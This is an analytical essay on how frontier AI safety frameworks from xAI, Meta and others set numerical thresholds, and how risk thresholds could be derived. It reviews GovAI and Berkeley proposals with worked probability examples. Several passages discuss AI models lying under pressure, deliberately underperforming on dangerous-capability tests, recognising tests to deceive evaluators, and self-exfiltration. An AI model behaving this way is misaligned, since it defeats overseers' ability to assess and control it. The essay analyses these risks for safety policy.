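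The second criterion is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. For example, if a model says, when asked neutrally, that a heater was recalled, but denies the recall when told to act as the manufacturer's salesman, it is lying. If it wrongly denies the recall both times, it is mistaken but not dishonest. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) likewise defines lying as knowingly making false statements that are meant to be believed.

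In the same framework, xAI says it focuses on requests with a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. xAI doesn't explain how it derived the limit of 1 in 20 from that amount of harm, or why the limit for dishonesty is one half.

### Why an answer rate is not a probability of harm

The harm from a 5% answer rate depends on who is asking and how much the answers help them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each user asks one restricted question a year and one user in 100,000 is planning an attack. Without the model, each attacker has a 0.1% chance of success. An answer that mostly repeats a textbook raises this to 0.11%, while one that solves the hardest step raises it to 2%. The table gives the approximate extra chance of a successful attack each year.

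| | Answers add little | Answers add a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people ask | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Ten million people ask | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10 |

In the worst case, the ten million users include 100 attackers. The model answers five of them, and each becomes 1.9 percentage points more likely to carry out an attack, so the model adds 5 × 0.019, or about 0.1, attacks a year. The model gets the same test score in all four cases, yet the risk in the worst case is nearly 200 million times the risk in the mildest.

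The average also does not show which questions the model answers. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of being answered, someone who tries 20 wordings of a question has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the model always answers the same 5% of questions, anyone who needs one of those answers gets it on the first try. The risk could then be high or negligible, depending on whether those questions cover the step that stops most attackers.

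A company could work backwards from the risk it would accept to a pass mark. If it would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an extra attack, then in the worst case above the model could answer only about 1 in 19,000 restricted questions, and xAI's limit would be roughly 1,000 times too loose. With ten users, even a model that answered every restricted question would keep the yearly risk within 1 in 10,000.

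The derivation is much harder for MASK, because nobody knows how often lies lead to disaster. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls both thresholds "near-meaningless". According to a repost of the critique, MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning an AI that pursues harmful goals of its own. That seems mostly right, because a weak model may be unable to do much damage even if it lies constantly, while a very capable one needs to deceive its overseers only once, at a critical moment. xAI itself warned that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

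### What outsiders could check

The best argument for xAI's criteria is that outsiders could check them by running the same benchmark, which isn't possible for a phrase like "significant uplift". Everyone can also see when a company weakens its commitment by raising or deleting a published number.

xAI's criteria delivered only part of this. MASK is public, though xAI's April 2026 model card used a modified version. The restricted questions are xAI's own internal set, so outsiders had to rely on the company to report the result, and *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* complained that it hadn't said whether it met the limit. The criterion with the clearer connection to mass casualties was therefore the harder one to check. xAI also allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a particular benchmark had identified, so even a failed test wouldn't necessarily have stopped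 it.

Test scores can still be useful when they are tied to a stated risk tolerance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who graded the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, want each company to set one measurable threshold for danger and another for how well its safeguards must work once a model reaches the first. A risk model would have to show that meeting the second threshold keeps the remaining risk within the company's stated tolerance. xAI set a number for its safeguards without a risk tolerance to derive it from.

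### xAI removed its numbers and Meta added some

In its version of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) kept both pass marks and said it planned to add more. It also adopted California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which covers the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

The version that took effect six months later, on 30 June 2026, dropped both pass marks. In it, xAI (2026) says it will estimate the probability and severity of each risk, apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin, and develop, release or use a model only if the risks are acceptable. This method is closer to a real risk threshold than two test scores were, and the promise now covers development. But xAI doesn't publish the criteria, the risk tiers or the size of the margin, so outsiders can check less than before, though xAI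 may have good numbers internally.

By then, Meta had added test scores of its own. In 2025 it had argued that the science of evaluation couldn't yet support fixed numbers for uplift. Version 2 includes several numerical criteria, some of which Meta calls illustrative:

- **Hacking:** A model that scores below 75% in every category of simple challenges counts as "moderate or lower". The score is the chance of solving a challenge at least once in ten tries, so a model with a 13% chance on each independent try would reach 75%. One that reaches it in any category counts provisionally as High until Meta has run harder tests.
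- **Biological weapons:** On BioTIER, a test of refusals, a protected model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around its safeguards.
- **Loss of control:** A model must score at least 40% on MASK, but only once it can do things like complete two-hour software tasks or carry out a malicious task alongside the one its user requested.

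The hacking criterion is sensible, because a low bar for further testing does little harm if it is wrong. Tying the MASK score to capability partly answers the objection that lying matters little in a weak model. However, if the score is the share of answers that aren't lies, Meta would accept a model that lies up to 60% of the time, a looser limit than xAI's old one.

The biology criterion is harder to defend. A model could give unsafe answers to 60% of BioTIER questions under adversarial attack and still pass, though Meta says it may set a stricter requirement when the danger is greater. Meta would need to explain why such a model can't substantially contribute to a biological attack. One possible reason is that most of the questions cover minor steps, but a percentage alone can't establish that.

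### The four-part test

| | Size of harm | Numerical probability | Period and unit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | No figure | None | The unit is a model; no period | Stop development at Critical; no release at High |
| Meta, April 2026 | No figure | None | The unit is a model in a planned deployment; no period | Continue only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate |
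| xAI, August 2025 | Yes: over 100 deaths or $1 billion | None for harm | The unit is a system; no period | Deploy only below both test limits, unless benefits outweigh the risk |
| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | Promises an estimate but publishes no limit | The unit is a model; no period | Develop, release or use only if the risk is acceptable |

All four versions fail. xAI's August 2025 framework came closest because it had a size of harm and a decision, though they were only loosely connected, but it had no probability of harm. The 1 in 20 figure is the share of test questions that a model may answer, not the probability of harm. To pass, xAI would have had to state what yearly chance of its models contributing to 100 deaths it would accept.

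## The Centre for the Governance of AI's case for risk thresholds

xAI could have connected its pass marks to harm only by starting from the risk it was willing to accept and working back to a test score. Koessler and colleagues made the general case for this approach in June 2024, the month after the Seoul summit. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

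The Centre for the Governance of AI's paper does not propose a number for the risk threshold. It mentions a 0.01% increase in the risk of someone acquiring a biological weapon only to illustrate that a company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model.

The recommendation is a compromise between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Risk thresholds address what society cares about, but nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably enough to depend on the estimates. Companies can test capabilities with much less uncertainty, but a capability threshold that nobody has compared with a risk limit may be far too strict or far too loose.

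### Direct and indirect use

Most industries that have risk thresholds use them directly. Before a risky activity, a company estimates the risk and compares it with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk again.

With indirect use, the company does this work in advance and turns the result into a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues describe three steps:

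1. Define the risk threshold.
2. Build risk models that trace the paths from a capability to harm. Ideally these would cover every path, but that is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology, so companies may have to begin with a few key scenarios.
3. Identify the capabilities that would push risk over the threshold, and the safeguards that would keep it under. Evidence can include near misses, small-scale harm and the trend in capabilities.

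The company can then test each new model for the capabilities identified in step 3, without estimating the risk from scratch. US nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to decide which general requirements power plants must meet.

OpenAI's framework resembles steps 2 and 3 without step 1. In a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, its capability thresholds mark "a meaningful increase in risk of severe harm", so the word "meaningful" serves as the limit.

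Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates improve. If the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, a company might have to run more tests, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. A company might also estimate that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk but keep the threshold because the capability is very beneficial or because it has good reason to distrust the estimate.

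This caution is understandable, but it weakens the four-part test's last requirement, that a decision depend on the result. A company could set a risk threshold, estimate that its model exceeds it, release the model anyway and still claim to have followed the advice.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the annual probability of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose somebody attempts such an attack once every 20 years on average, or 0.05 times a year. For small probabilities, the added risk is roughly the number of attempts a year multiplied by the increase in their success rate. The model may therefore raise the success rate by at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. If 1% of attempts would succeed without the model, it may raise that to at most 1.2%.

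If safeguards block the model's help in 90% of the attempts where people seek it, only a tenth of those attempts benefit, so the model may raise the success rate of that tenth by 2 percentage points. The company then has two capability thresholds, one for a model without safeguards and a higher one for a model with them.

Both depend on the number of attempts. If there are 0.5 a year instead of 0.05, each allowance falls tenfold:

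| Attempts a year | Allowed increase without safeguards | Allowed increase with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 0.02 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |

Even with a precise risk limit, the capability threshold is imprecise when the inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten. A company that assumes 0.05 attempts when the true figure is 0.5 will approve a model that adds 1 in 1,000 a year to the risk, ten times the limit, even if its tests and arithmetic are correct. The safeguards matter just as much, because if they stopped 99% of assisted attempts instead of 90%, the allowance in the first row would rise from 2 points to 20.

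Measuring the increase is also hard. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.2% reliably, an experiment would need more than 40,000 people with the model and as many without it. In practice, a company would test something cruder, such as whether novices can complete a particular laboratory procedure, and ask experts what the result implies for a real attack.

Rough estimates are still enough for the clear cases. In every cell of the table, a model that raises the success rate by 5 points is over the limit, and one that raises it by 0.01 points is under it. The company needs to know the number of attempts only for models in between.

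### Five arguments for risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues give five reasons to use risk thresholds:

- They concern the harm a company's decisions could do to other people, so they can help align its conduct with what society cares about. A capability threshold may restrict a harmless capability or miss a dangerous one.
- They allow consistent spending on safety. A company can measure cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and hold both to the same level.
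- They attach a consequence to risk estimates, which a company might otherwise produce and ignore.
- They make the company decide what is acceptable before it sees the result, when it has less reason to talk itself into a generous answer.
- They leave companies free to find better or cheaper safeguards, so a regulator doesn't have to prescribe measures that soon become outdated.

The argument about consistency is the weakest, as the authors partly concede, because a company could get the same benefit by estimating its risks and spending accordingly, without setting any limit. A regulator who sets only a limit, to avoid requiring safeguards that become outdated, has to check each company's estimates and might have to produce its own, which takes a lot of expertise.

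The companies' actions since then support the argument about deciding in advance more than the other arguments. For example, when Anthropic reworded CB-2, its novel-weapons threshold, in May 2026, it had no published risk limit that outsiders could use to check whether the change allowed more risk.

### The problem of unreliable estimates

The main argument against risk thresholds is that estimating risk from frontier AI is extremely hard. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare and may come about in ways nobody has thought of. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attempt an attack. Koessler and colleagues reply that better methods and data on near misses could improve the estimates, and that decisions should depend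 on the estimates only as far as they are reliable.

Two years later, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, applied the indirect method to cyberattacks. For each of several types of attack, they multiplied the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, with and without AI, then added up the differences. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, giving the public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year.

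For comparison, they used $1 billion a year, adapted from the damage figure in California's legal definition of a catastrophe. To stay below it, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. They stress that the inputs are their own illustrative assumptions. Nearly three-quarters of the added harm comes from phishing and other common crimes. California's figure applies to a single incident, and none of these crimes would reach it individually.

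Their results resemble those in the table above. The risk from public access exceeds the benchmark across the whole tenfold range of starting estimates. Whether giving access only to vetted users would be safe enough depends on the assumptions, and this is closer to the question companies face.

Anterola and colleagues then proposed a capability threshold that would require stronger safeguards as soon as a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, using a fixed amount of computation, at a rate distinguishable from zero. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten, while the four earlier models they list never did. The threshold is sensible and outsiders could check it, but it doesn't depend on the harm calculation. The researchers chose it because it marks a visible jump in ability, not because it corresponds to an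 acceptable level of harm.

They found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a threshold, and gave no figures for the number of attempts or the deaths per attack. Without the number of attempts, nobody could choose between the two rows of the worked example.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems with risk models that a workshop of 22 experts found. When data are poor, small changes in the assumptions can produce large differences in the result. Researchers can't check a model against past catastrophes, because the ones they are worried about haven't happened. And since a risk model covers only the scenarios its makers thought to include, its estimate may be only a lower bound, whereas a regulator applying a limit needs confidence that the true risk isn't higher.

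Jackson and colleagues nevertheless want more quantification. They suggest building several risk models on different assumptions and comparing the results, as climate scientists do. Two models may give different estimates of the damage but still show that the same safeguard would help most. This can help a company decide how to spend a limited safety budget, but not whether it has exceeded its risk threshold.

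*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes a related proposal. It aims to show how Bayesian networks, which are maps of causes and effects with probabilities attached, can turn qualitative thresholds into measurable ones. It does not propose new thresholds.

### Three other objections

Another objection is that a general-purpose AI model is like electricity, in that people can use it in countless ways its supplier can't foresee and shouldn't have to prevent. Koessler and colleagues take this seriously but point out that courts already deal with the problem, since the law doesn't hold people responsible for everything they help to cause. A regulator could likewise specify which harms count. The case for limits on AI developers is strongest when a single event could do large-scale harm and there is no downstream company to hold accountable.

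A risk threshold also gives companies an incentive to produce low risk estimates. The number of attempts in the worked example is a matter of judgement, and a company that wants to release a model has reason to prefer 0.05 to 0.5. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest having different assessors estimate how much a model helps with each step, such as acquiring or releasing a pathogen.

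Splitting the question makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the total, but it can produce a different error. Jackson and colleagues warn that most current risk models treat the steps as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step is probably good at others. An attack with five steps, each with a 20% chance of success, would succeed about 0.03% of the time if the steps were independent (0.2⁵), but could succeed up to 20% of the time if the same skill decided all five. Assessors can avoid this error by estimating how likely each step is given that the attackers have completed all the earlier ones, which is how Anterola and colleagues define their probabilities.

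The last objection is that choosing an acceptable level of risk involves value judgements on which people deeply disagree, such as how much a life is worth, how much future generations count and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. They see the difficulty as a reason to start the discussion early. This seems right, though it supports public debate more clearly than a numerical limit, because people can debate whether a release was justified without agreeing on a number.

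### Choices that come before the number

Anyone setting a risk threshold must first decide which risks it covers. For rocket launches, US regulators used to set three separate limits, each of 30 in a million, for the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total barely changed, from 90 to 100 in a million, although the new limit looks more than three times as lenient as each of the old ones. Similarly, a limit for biological attacks alone should be stricter than a limit for every way AI could kill people.

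Merging limits changes what a company can trade off. A launch with a debris risk of 80 in a million and almost no other risk would have failed the old rule but passes the new one. Ziosi and colleagues list the equivalent question for AI as unresolved, asking how companies should combine several risks into one judgement and whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Some harms, such as discrimination and the erosion of trust, have no obvious unit in common with deaths.

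The period a threshold covers also matters. A limit on the harm expected within 12 months would fit a company's yearly planning, but it would exclude much of the risk from releasing a model, because developing a biological weapon may take several years. The threshold probably has to cover the whole world, since AI companies sell their services globally and a cyberattack can hit any connected system.

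A threshold also needs a rule about causation. The basic legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the model. That test alone would include far too much, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold might cover only direct effects. Harm to users and harm by criminals would then count, but harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI would not.

For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, the Centre generally prefers to limit marginal risk, meaning the increase in risk over a baseline. It wants that increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Choosing the baseline remains a problem, especially if the baseline includes systems that competitors are only expected to release. Each company could then justify a reckless release by predicting that its competitors will be reckless.

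### How much risk to accept

Regulators have used three main methods to choose the level of a risk threshold. Some have looked at the risks people accept in everyday life, such as driving. Most appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. A few have weighed costs and benefits systematically.

Copying other regulators' thresholds works fairly well for the risk to one person, where many regulators have settled on 1 in a million a year. It works much less well for events that kill many people at once. In a Sandia National Laboratories survey cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million, in British rules for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. The two regulators' thresholds for unacceptable risk are just as far apart,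 at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion.

Part of this 100,000-fold gap may come from scope, since one tunnel is a much smaller source of risk than a whole transport system. Even so, a regulator that copies an existing limit still has to choose which one. The invented limit in the worked example happens to match the British unacceptable level. Replacing it with the Swiss one would cut the first allowance from 0.2 to 0.000002 percentage points, which would rule out almost any model that helps an attacker at all.

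Attitudes to very large accidents also differ. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 10 people and 1 in a billion a year for those that kill 1,000. The limit is therefore 10,000 times as strict for accidents that are 100 times as deadly, whereas a regulator that cared only about expected deaths would have made it 100 times as strict.

Since AI's benefits may be unlike those of any other industry, Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to weigh costs and benefits after all. This involves three judgements:

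- **Benefits against harms.** Greater benefits justify a looser limit, but they are hard to measure. Maritime regulators estimated how much benefit outweighs the risk of one death by using airline revenues. AI revenues would leave out much of the value of, say, a scientific breakthrough.
- **The cost of safeguards.** A regulator can loosen the limit when risk is expensive to reduce. Or it can set two limits, as in British nuclear regulation, so that cost matters only between them.
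- **Uncertainty.** The worse and less reversible the harm, the larger the margin of safety should be.

Ziosi and colleagues are more sceptical of cost-benefit analysis. They consider it poorly suited to decisions where safety is critical and uncertainty is high, because it struggles with harms and public benefits that nobody can quantify. They mention methods from climate policy that test a decision against many possible futures, but note that these methods are largely untested for frontier AI. Their objection is strong, because weighing benefits adds more uncertain estimates to those that already make the risk hard to calculate.

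A margin of safety is easier to apply. In the worked example, a tenfold margin would cut the first allowance from 0.2 points to 0.02, which is just enough if attempts are ten times as common as the company assumed. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI companies often include no such margin in their thresholds.

Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limits, because the public bears most of the harm and companies have weaker incentives to protect it, but they think companies should set them if regulators don't. They conclude that someone still has to define, among other things, the acceptable levels for different types of risk. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still listed how to tie the acceptance of risk to actual harm as an open problem, and they proposed no solution.

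## Berkeley's recommended thresholds for intolerable risk

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends limits, which Koessler and colleagues left others to choose. Raman and Madkour's team wrote the report at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, in response to the promises that companies and governments had made in Seoul. Most of the limits concern what a model can do. The team set them low on purpose because nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely the harm is.

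### From misuse to discrimination and lost jobs

Raman and colleagues define intolerable risks as risks of severe harm to public safety or human rights, of inequality or economic loss, or of "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm may come from deliberate misuse, a system failure or a chain of events that nobody intended. The definition is much broader than the companies' frameworks, which mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It doesn't specify how large a harm must be to count as severe, or how likely the harm must be for the risk to count as intolerable.

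The team's first draft, from November 2024, covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. The researchers widened it after a workshop that December with people from companies, universities, civil society and government, and after reading the second draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They concluded that the most likely harms would build up gradually as organisations adopted AI in critical areas such as healthcare and lending. Large-scale discrimination or automation could deepen inequality without any single catastrophe. They also worried that focusing only on futuristic misuse would let companies avoid responsibility for harm happening now.

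That is a good reason to study these harms, but the word "intolerable" fits them poorly. The usual response to an intolerable risk is to stop development, which makes little sense when the harm depends on how people use the model. A model that is unfair to loan applicants may be fine for writing code. Raman and colleagues accept this, and suggest that for some risks the response could be to restrict certain uses rather than halt development.

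### The eight thresholds

A model presents an intolerable risk if it meets any of the conditions for a category.

| Category | Recommended threshold |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Is "substantially more useful" than internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals for learning about, planning or carrying out an attack |
| Cyber operations | Has enough expertise and ingenuity to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks; changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop; or makes attacks on previously unaffected targets more efficient or effective, which significantly changes the threat |
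| Model autonomy | Carries out open-ended machine-learning tasks that contribute to critical steps in improving models; can copy itself or smuggle itself out; could help develop offensive lethal autonomous weapons; or substantially accelerates research in AI, robotics or other sensitive fields |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Helps fraudsters obtain sensitive information or clone identities better than existing techniques do; or produces misinformation that causes immediate severe harm, which faster spread could worsen |
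| Deception | Can "substantially and persistently" deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety |
| Toxicity, including sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images | Complies with requests for illegal toxic content; or its output has a strong link to large-scale violence or human rights violations |
| Discrimination | Shows more bias than acceptable industry standards allow, with a substantial disparity in outcomes or effectiveness; regular audits should also look for effects that build up over time |
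| Socioeconomic disruption | Can displace a substantial number of jobs without adequate mitigations, such as a basic income, so that large groups become impoverished with no means to subsist |

Raman and colleagues want thresholds to be specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion. Most entries in the table don't meet that standard, because evaluators can interpret words like "substantial" and "highly sophisticated" differently.

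Under a footnote to the discrimination threshold, a disparity is usually minor if the rate of good outcomes for one group is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the rate for another. A lender that approves 50% of applicants from one group and 38% from another has a ratio of 0.76, outside this range. But the threshold itself refers to "acceptable industry standards", which is odd because the report argues against leaving risk tolerances to industry.

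The threshold for socioeconomic disruption is even harder for a developer to apply. Testing a model before release can't show whether displaced workers could subsist, because that depends largely on governments.

### What "substantially more useful" means

The team worked out the CBRN threshold in the most detail. A "substantial" increase in risk is more than a detectable one but may be less than a "severe" one. The team counts an increase as severe if a model brings a non-expert up to the level of a human expert.

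They recommend measuring the increase with a human uplift study. Participants plan a fictitious attack, some using only the internet and others using the AI model as well. Specialists rate the plans, and the difference between the two groups' ratings is the uplift. When Meta tested its Llama 3 model this way, the specialists scored each plan at four stages of the attack, for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success.

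Under Raman and colleagues' proposal, a model is over the limit if it does any one of these things at any relevant stage:

- It raises the probability that an attacker who makes an attempt will succeed by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of the plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale.
- It takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert level, provided that the gain is at least 10 points. If novices score 20 and experts score 60, a model that lifts novices to 40 has crossed.

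Because these studies have few participants, the measured uplift may differ a lot from the true uplift. Raman and colleagues suggest that developers check either whether the average uplift is below the limit or, more strictly, whether the upper end of the confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) is below it.

In a hypothetical study, 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 18 of 50 succeed with it. The measured uplift is 16 points, well under the 25-point limit. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 33 points, so the true uplift could be above the limit. Raman and colleagues would have the developer run a larger study. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to about 7 to 25 points, and its upper end (24.7) is just below the limit. The stricter test is better because developers gain no advantage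 from running a small, imprecise study.

The 25-point limit has two weaknesses. It counts percentage points, so a model that raises the chance of success at a stage from 1% to 25% stays just under it, despite making success 25 times as likely. Gains below the limit can also multiply across stages. If a model raises the chance of completing each stage of a four-stage attack from 20% to 40%, no stage reaches the limit, but the chance of completing all four rises 16-fold, from 0.16% to 2.56%. Raman and colleagues warn that capabilities can combine to increase risk, but their numerical limits don't account for this.

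The researchers also don't derive the 25 points from any amount of harm. The figure roughly matches a threshold Anthropic had used in testing Claude 3 Opus, a 25-point increase in accuracy, which the researchers took as their level for "substantial".

### Baselines and margins of safety

The CBRN threshold compares a model with the internet and the technical literature. Raman and colleagues say that comparing it with other AI models can also be informative, but warn against using other released models as the only baseline. They think this could lead to "exponential growth in risk" as more models come out each year.

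For example, if three successive models each scored 20 points higher than the one before, none would cross a 25-point limit measured against its predecessor, but the third would add 60 points measured against the internet. The danger is greater for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a developer can't withdraw one after release, whereas a company can shut off access to a closed model that turns out to be too dangerous.

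The right baseline also depends on the attacker. A web search is a reasonable comparison for someone with little training. For a skilled attacker, Raman and colleagues would also compare the model with specialist textbooks and test whether the model makes biological design tools or automated laboratories easier to use. They cite a drug-discovery AI model that, after researchers slightly modified it, generated 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, some predicted to be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

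Raman and colleagues advocate "good, not perfect" thresholds, because research on these risks is scarce and waiting for precise estimates could mean acting only after a disaster. They want limits with a margin of safety, at about the substantial level and below the severe one. They would set a firm limit earlier for CBRN weapons than for cyberattacks, since physical defences usually take longer to build than software patches.

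The Berkeley researchers don't want a threshold so low that any measurable increase in risk crosses it, because that would punish companies for running sensitive tests. A small increase should instead lead a company to investigate further and invest in safeguards.

The margin matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove safeguards with a little further training. Raman and colleagues suggest a limit halfway to expert level for these models. In the CBRN case study, however, they apply the halfway rule to every model, so they favor stricter limits for open-weight models in principle but give no separate number.

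Raman and colleagues also argue that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, since people could get around virtually all of them at the time. Companies, by contrast, take safeguards into account. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra after deciding that its safeguards were good enough. Astra's hacking ability meets the first condition in the cyber row of the table. Under Raman and colleagues' proposal, whether OpenAI should have released Astra depends on whether the cyber threshold ignores safeguards, but they don't specify which thresholds do.

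### Deception and misinformation

Two further case studies test the approach on risks that are harder to measure than weapons uplift.

A model that can deceive its evaluators undermines every other threshold. For example, it might deliberately do badly on a test of biological weapons knowledge, be judged safe, and later help a terrorist. Raman and colleagues doubt that anyone can detect this kind of deception reliably, so they propose testing for an ability it requires, which is telling whether the model is being tested or is in real use. They consider the risk intolerable if the model can do this with at least 60% accuracy, unless there is strong evidence that it is aligned.

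Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the limit leaves a fair margin. A model with 60% accuracy might still mistake about 40% of tests for real use, and would have no reason to hide its abilities in those. The test also needs to be reasonably long. With 100 questions, a model that guesses has about a 3% chance of scoring 60 or more.

The greater problem is that a model could hide this ability too. A model that recognises every test could answer at random, score 50% and pass. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this and call the 60% limit preliminary. They are much more confident in the general rule against deceiving evaluators, though nobody can apply that rule without a reliable test.

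For misinformation, the Berkeley paper recommends estimating how often a model is wrong, how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy (when it claims 90% confidence, it should be right 90% of the time), how severe the consequences would be and how far an error could spread. The paper doesn't propose one number for all models, because a wrong answer about house plants does much less harm than a wrong answer about vaccines in a pandemic. It recommends that regulators bar a model from sensitive uses if both the uncertainty and the estimated risk are high.

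As a precedent, the report cites a US standard for emergency injectors, which deliver drugs such as adrenaline. It gives the required reliability as 99.99% and mistakenly equates this with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, when 99.99% allows 1 failure in 10,000. Still, a limit on how often a device may fail is closer to a real risk threshold than anything in the table.

### Who should set the limits, and would companies stop?

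Raman and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't set risk tolerances alone, because their priorities differ from the public's and because countries differ in how much harm they can bear. Infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poor one. The researchers want regulators to set acceptable levels of harm and developers to prove that their models stay within them.

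In support, they cite an expert survey, according to which 51–78% of experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. The survey didn't ask that. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts to rate 27 safety measures. One was a package in which a third party, such as a regulator or standards body, sets limits on risk or capability, and companies prepare to halt development and deployment immediately after a breach. Experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk:

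- disruption of critical sectors;
- harm to democratic processes;
- CBRN and other serious risks to public health and safety;
- bias and discrimination.

Between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that the package would work, depending on the risk. The survey didn't ask about thresholds set by the companies themselves, which might have drawn similar agreement. Uuk and colleagues also caution that agreeing isn't the same as endorsing, because an expert can think a measure is effective but too costly.

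The experts were asked to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. Several commented that the measures' effectiveness depended on these generous assumptions. Only 76 of the 303 people invited completed the survey. People working in industry made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of those who completed it.

Raman and colleagues also report that almost 97% of the experts thought an immediate halt was technically feasible. That figure refers to the whole package and counts everyone except the about two people who ticked "not feasible", an option for measures that scientists don't yet understand well enough to implement robustly. In written comments, experts said suitable thresholds were hard to define, particularly for bias and effects on democracy. Several also doubted that companies under competitive pressure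 would halt development after a breach.

The measure was still among the eight that Uuk and colleagues recommended to policymakers, and more than 40% of the experts put it among their ten best. But it was rated lower than independent audits before release (62–87%) and reporting of safety incidents (70–91%).

The OECD survey that Schuett and colleagues published six months after the Berkeley report is better evidence against letting companies set thresholds alone, because the experts surveyed clearly rejected the idea.

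### Conservative compared with what?

The Berkeley report contains several inconsistencies, and most of them come from the missing probability.

Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute" and can think of no benefit that would justify making less than every reasonable effort to avoid them. But they write that novices' access to knowledge about CBRN weapons might be tolerable if they had almost no chance of using it successfully, for instance because they couldn't get the materials. These positions are compatible if "absolute" means only that no benefit can outweigh a risk once it is intolerable. That reading requires deciding how likely success must be before the risk becomes intolerable, and the report gives no figure.

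Its examples of fully quantified thresholds leave the figures blank. One would apply when a model speeds up AI development by y%, with a z% increase in the likelihood of losing control. This has the form of a risk threshold, but z is difficult to set. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, an article the same researchers published in Tech Policy Press in June 2025, sets no minimum likelihood at all. It describes a threshold as a measurable point at which dangerous scenarios "become possible".

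Raman and colleagues are also unclear about what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. They write that some thresholds should lead to better risk management rather than a halt. That would suit an early warning, but they describe a model past the threshold as already presenting an intolerable risk. They also want the autonomy threshold set several levels below self-replication, yet their table uses self-replication as a threshold. Although they want to prevent harm, the table's condition for misinformation applies only once a model's output is causing severe harm.

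Because of this uncertainty, the Berkeley paper recommends setting capability limits conservatively. Whether a limit of 25 percentage points is conservative depends on how often people attempt attacks. In the previous section's worked example, the limit on added risk was 1 in 10,000 a year, with 0.05 attempts a year. A model that raises the chance that a whole attack succeeds by 25 points would add a risk of 0.05 × 0.25, or about 1 in 80 a year, which is 125 times the limit. With ten times as many attempts, the added risk would be 1 in 8 a year.

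The 25-point limit could also be too strict. Uplift studies score written plans, and a much better plan may barely improve a novice's chance of making a working weapon. If the real chance of success rose by only a thousandth of the measured gain, a 25-point uplift would raise it by 0.025 points, an eighth of the increase allowed in the worked example.

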